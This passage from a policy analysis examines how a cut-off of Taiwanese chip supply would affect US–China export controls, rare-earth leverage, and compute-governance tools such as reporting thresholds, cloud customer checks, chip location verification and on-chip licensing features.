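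Smuggling could grow outside Taiwan as well. Bromley and Freymann warn that if Washington tried to force other countries to stop trading with China, those countries would develop overland smuggling routes and pay in currencies other than the dollar. US export controls would then start to fail when Washington most needed them. AI chips are particularly easy to smuggle because a small crate can be worth millions of dollars. This risk is a reason to concentrate enforcement on a few critical goods and leave the rest of China's trade alone.

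### China's counter-controls

China's strongest reply would be to withhold rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many kinds of precision equipment, including chipmaking machines. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also produced 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in power electronics and radio chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

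The events of 2025 show how China might use this power. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths. In October, soon after Washington brought in its ownership rule for subsidiaries of listed companies, China went much further. Its new rule covered technology in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, so $150,000 worth would have been enough to cover a $150 million lithography machine. Trump responded by threatening 100% tariffs and a ban on critical software.

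After the two presidents met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States reportedly agreed to delay its ownership rule (Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025)). Beijing had obtained relief from a US export control in about a month. But the US concession was small, because the main limits on AI chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place and Trump still refused to sell Blackwell chips to China.

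China has maintained the threat since then. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of the October rules only until 10 January 2027, and of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. Ordinary licence requirements and a ban on sales to US military users remain, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing could therefore stop shipments at short notice, and its licensing officials already know a good deal about who buys what. US officials have pressed China to carry out its promises on rare earths in full.

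In a war, the two sides' export controls would take effect at different speeds. Factories that make magnets could stop within weeks if they had no stocks, while the loss of parts would probably take months to affect Chinese chip plants. Stocks of magnets, gallium and rare earths would help to close that gap, and unlike AI chips they do not become obsolete. The pauses in export controls are a good time to buy them. Japan and the Netherlands would need stocks too, because China could press them to keep servicing its factories. China has already restricted rare-earth exports to Japan, Mint reported.

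### Trading controls for an open strait

China could also demand looser export controls as part of a deal to end a crisis. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might blockade Taiwan or take some outlying islands, then demand concessions without invading. It says a US government that did not expect AI to become very powerful might not mind giving up the controls, and might see a new market for American companies. China does seem to want concessions on semiconductors. Collins (2026), writing about the Hormuz crisis, ranked concessions on Taiwan, semiconductors and trade third among China's priorities, behind the regime's survival and avoiding a military clash with the United States, but ahead of Iran's survival as a partner.

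The case for such a trade is that the United States would lose far more compute than China if the strait closed. US buyers would lose about 4.7 million H100-equivalents each month. If the United States led China by about nine to one after six months, it could allow China roughly 500,000 extra chips for each month a deal cut from the blockade and still keep that lead. A deal would also avoid the much larger economic losses of a long blockade or a war.

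The main argument against loosening export controls in exchange for reopening the strait is that it would reward coercion. If closing the strait won China better chips, Beijing would have a reason to close it again, and other governments would see that coercion works. China could also go back on the deal within days by sending its coast guard back, while Washington could not recover the chips it had sold or take back what Chinese engineers had learned about running EUV machines.

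Conceding finished chips would add to China's stock once, and those chips would then age, whereas conceding better chipmaking tools would raise its output every year. Tools that added 2 million H100-equivalents a year would give China 500,000 every three months. Unfortunately, Beijing probably wants tools most. It has discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so offering it a million H200s might achieve very little.

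Washington could reduce these risks by copying China's use of short pauses. It could license chip deliveries or servicing for two or three months at a time and renew the licences only while ships and planes moved freely. Servicing suits this approach because factories need it continually, so China would lose the benefit soon after the visits stopped. EUV machines are unsuitable because China would keep them if the deal broke down. The Dutch and Japanese governments would also have to agree to any deal on their companies' tools.

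Congress could write the export controls into law, as several pending bills would, so that the president could not lift them on his own. That would make it harder for China to win concessions by force, and might make an attempt less attractive. But it would also remove one of the few things Washington could offer to end a blockade without fighting.

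## What would a cut-off do to rules that govern AI through chips?

A cut-off would shift the focus of chip-based rules from new sales to the roughly 53 million H100-equivalents already sold. Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs, and includes export controls, reporting duties for large training runs and customer checks by cloud companies. Rules about who may use existing chips would keep working, but safeguards that designers have to build into new chips would take years longer to spread.

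### Why chips are easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Inspectors can detect it, owners can withhold it, anyone can count it, and very few companies make it. A cut-off would affect each of these properties differently.

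**Detecting compute.** Developers train large models in data centres that need building permits and a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. A 100-megawatt site could run roughly 70,000 H100s. In a cut-off, inspectors would have few new sites to find, but owners would have more reason to hide existing ones because destroyed chips would be harder to replace. If an attack destroyed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, replacing its 1.4 million H100-equivalents would take about four months of the chips still reaching the United States, compared with about nine days of normal deliveries. Operators could put data centres underground or inside other industrial buildings, though nobody has shown that this works for AI supercomputers.

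A chip's owner can stop other people from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. The US government mostly restricts access to chips when they are sold. If a cut-off left few new chips to sell, the companies that own existing chips, mainly a few large American firms, would control who could use them. Washington could order those firms to turn customers away, but it could do little about a Chinese company that already had chips in its own building.

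**Counting compute.** A cut-off would make AI chips easier to count, because the stock would barely grow instead of more than doubling each year. It would be harder to track chips that owners write off. If owners wrote off 5% of the stock as failed each year, that would be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. If a tenth of those still worked and were sold secretly, about 260,000 would go missing, roughly a quarter of what China might make in a year. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest inspectors would have to check chips reported as broken as well as working ones.

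**Concentrated production.** Chip production outside China would at first become more concentrated, because almost all new AI chips made there in the first year would come from TSMC's first Arizona plant, where US law applies directly. Worldwide, though, production would become less concentrated. China might make 1 million H100-equivalents against 5 million elsewhere, which would raise its share of new chips from about 1% to about 17%. Washington would have no control over those Chinese chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that rules governing AI through chips depend on a concentration of chipmaking that governments cannot count on keeping.

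Scarcity would also make smuggling more profitable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), by a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, explains that smugglers now exploit the long chain of server makers, distributors and resellers between a chip designer and its customer. After a cut-off, they would have to get most of their chips from working data centres. About 11 million H100-equivalents would be outside the United States and China at the start of 2027, and a tenth of them would match a year of Chinese production. Smugglers probably could not get that many, because a buyer would have to offer more than the owner could earn by renting the chips out for several years at shortage prices. The most likely sellers would be companies that had gone bankrupt or lost their power supply. CNAS argued in May that the existing chip shortage made action against smuggling more urgent.

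### Reporting thresholds

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. A US order of October 2023 also required developers to report large training runs, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Rules like these depend on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US or the UK has set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

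A compute threshold would still apply after a cut-off, because it counts operations no matter which chips perform them. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,300 H100-equivalents could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. They would draw less than 2 megawatts, too little to spot from outside, so regulators would still depend on honest reports.

The bigger problem for compute thresholds is algorithmic progress. In the earlier two-year estimates, algorithms become 4.6 times as efficient if experiments are the bottleneck and 36 times as efficient if AI researchers make up for the missing chips. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would then take between 2.8 × 10^23 and 2.2 × 10^24, well under the EU's limit. A cut-off might therefore make a threshold become outdated more slowly, but would not prevent it.

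Scarcity would also encourage developers to exploit existing loopholes. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a large model but never releases it, then uses its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Companies short of chips would want smaller models anyway. Some researchers have recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the company's 2026 Claude models were trained with less than that, so the higher threshold would exclude them.

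### Customer checks by cloud companies

Governments can require companies that rent out chips to find out who their customers are, as banks must. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 does this for Chinese users of foreign data centres. According to National Law Review, it can apply to chips that a data centre installed before the rule existed. If an owner in Malaysia starts renting more than the permitted amount of compute to a Chinese company, it needs a US licence even if it buys no new chips.

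The penalty would work less well during a cut-off. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit and fail to get a licence risk future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An owner who expected no new chips for years would not fear losing them. Washington could still threaten to withhold software updates, spare parts or access to American customers. Malaysia's government could also help, as it plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use.

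A cut-off would make cloud companies' checks on customers harder to evade in one respect. Today a customer that one company rejects can try another, or split its work among several. In a shortage, few cloud companies would have spare capacity, and new customers would probably face more questions.

Identity checks do not show what a customer is doing. Cloud companies already record power use, network traffic and chip-hours for billing, and Ansari cites a classifier that used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. If a cloud company ran 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 were AI training, and the classifier was wrong 5% of the time, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. Researchers have also not systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

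### Checking where chips are

The most promising location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer correctly. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the answer within 5 milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is at most 750 km away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer alone doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delays.

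This location check matters in a cut-off because it can work on existing chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, concludes that software alone could do the check fairly cheaply. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), Autumn Dorsey, then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s.

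CSET researchers compared five kinds of location check and found that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals, but the researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement.

The chip industry has been more sceptical in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require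 some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking tool, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if these were all Blackwell GPUs abroad, they would make up only about 2% of the compute outside the United States and China.

The Chip Security Act would do less in a cut-off than in normal times. The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips that companies export or transfer abroad (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). With only about 1 million new chips a year reaching buyers outside the United States and China, the bill would miss most of the 11 million already there unless they moved. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections,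 which give a smuggler time to move chips back before the inspector arrives. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

Even a perfect location check would not identify a chip's user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Governments would also need to check customers. A chip already smuggled into China could stay offline, in which case the check would show that it was missing but would not help recover it.

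### Features built into new chips

Some proposals would go further and have each chip enforce the rules. A meter on the chip could count its operations, and an off-switch could stop it unless a regulator renewed its licence. In one design Ansari describes, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each check the licence. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

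How quickly the features spread depends on how quickly new chips replace old ones. The next table illustrates this for countries outside China, which would have about 49 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027. It assumes that every new chip has the feature from the first day, that 5% of all chips fail each year, and that nobody can add the feature to old chips. The recovery case uses the earlier estimates for factories outside Taiwan, with 25 million H100-equivalents in the third year.

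| Share of compute with the feature | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 64% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| Cut-off, factories elsewhere recover | 10% | 26% | 49% | 67% |
| Cut-off, output stays at 5 million a year | 10% | 18% | 25% | 32% |

Without a cut-off, chips with the feature would provide half of all compute in less than a year. A cut-off would lengthen that to about three years if other factories recovered and eight if they did not. Older chips without the feature would soon make up too little of the total to train a leading model in normal growth, but in a cut-off they would still provide a third or more of all compute after four years, and owners would keep them running longer.

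The cut-off rows are probably optimistic, because the first replacement chips from Arizona would be existing designs. If the first chips with the feature arrived at the start of the third year, their share after four years would be 55% instead of 67%. Chip designers could add the feature when they refitted their processors for Samsung or Intel, but they would be reluctant to add anything that delayed their chips.

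A firmware update could provide a weaker substitute on existing chips. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, and it accepts only signed firmware. Engineers designed the counters for debugging, so a determined owner could probably tamper with them. They might be good enough for a government checking cooperative cloud companies, but not for one checking a rival state.

### The case that a cut-off would help

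Some people might welcome slower growth in compute. By the earlier estimates, a two-year cut-off would delay AI progress by six to 18 months, which would give researchers and regulators more time before models reached a given level of ability. A smaller stock of chips would also make an agreement between the United States and China easier to verify.

If the two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs and inspectors missed 1% of the world's chips outside China, the missed chips would total about 600,000 H100-equivalents two years into a cut-off, enough for six clusters of 100,000. Without a cut-off, they would total 3.2 million, enough for 32 such clusters. Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as possible today, so inspectors would not have to wait for features built into chips. They could also monitor chip factories, since fewer than two dozen plants in the world could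 make chips finer than 14 nm in 2023.

Inspectors would find it harder to check how many chips China has, though. TSMC's and Nvidia's records give outsiders some idea of how many Taiwanese-made chips are there, but outsiders would know much less about chips that SMIC made for Huawei.

A delay of six to 18 months might not lead to more safety work, because safety researchers would have to compete with customers for the chips they need for experiments. Even an 18-month delay would cover only the shortest estimate of the time needed to develop on-chip meters, so governments would have to start that work before a cut-off to benefit.

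The hopeful view has some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and within a year they had set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. A frightening quarantine of Taiwan that ended without much fighting could have a similar effect.

### The case that it would end cooperation

In a war over Taiwan, governments would probably treat leading AI models as weapons, keep secret where their chips were and what they were training, and refuse to let the other side's inspectors into their data centres. In July 2024, Beijing suspended arms-control talks with Washington over something much less serious, US arms sales to Taiwan.

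Developers would also have more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips or that work without large clusters. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Start-ups have avoided large clusters by training models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, on computers spread across continents. One project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results between sites only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise. Ansari thinks such methods could make large training runs difficult to detect within a decade, though nobody knows whether they can keep up with the frontier.

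This argument is strongest for small and medium-sized models. If algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, developers would still need big clusters for the most capable models, and governments could still find those clusters. The claim that war would end cooperation is harder to answer, because neither side can verify an agreement on compute without access to the other's territory or chips.

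### Chips as uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips with uranium. States that secured uranium could enforce rules and limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and they think control of AI chips could work in a similar way. To keep AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states, they want governments to track shipments and inventories, add location checks through firmware updates, and confirm that owners have scrapped old chips. China and the United States both have an interest in keeping chips from these groups, so this part of the plan could survive a tense period between them.

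A cut-off would make AI chips more like uranium in one way, because inspectors can account for a nearly fixed stock more easily. But the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb changes little, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model. An inventory of chips would have to cover smaller clusters each year to give the same protection.

The plan's other main part fits a Taiwan crisis much less well. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Blockading Taiwan would slow every American project at once, so a Chinese leader who accepted this logic might see a blockade as sabotage on a national scale. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more openness about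 data centres to keep the situation stable, and domestic chip factories to reduce the risk from Taiwan. But countries that could not replace lost chips would probably choose secrecy.

### What the US–China talks cover

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News 2026: *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026: *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

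Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

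None of these announcements limits chips or the size of training runs, so there is no compute agreement that a cut-off could make easier to verify. Trump does not seem to want such an agreement. At the same summit in Shenzhen, he rejected any international regulation that could restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026).

The talks have survived some friction. China held its large unannounced exercise around Taiwan in early November, and the US issued its remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed that rule, so Bessent's department was tightening chip controls while he was promoting the dialogue. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but at the meeting Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for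 keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). He also pressed Trump on Taiwan.

The incident channel is probably the part most likely to survive a quarantine, because neither side has to reveal how many chips it has. It could also be useful during a quarantine, when a cyberattack by an out-of-control AI system might be mistaken for the start of a war. But Beijing could suspend the channel as easily as it suspended the arms-control talks.
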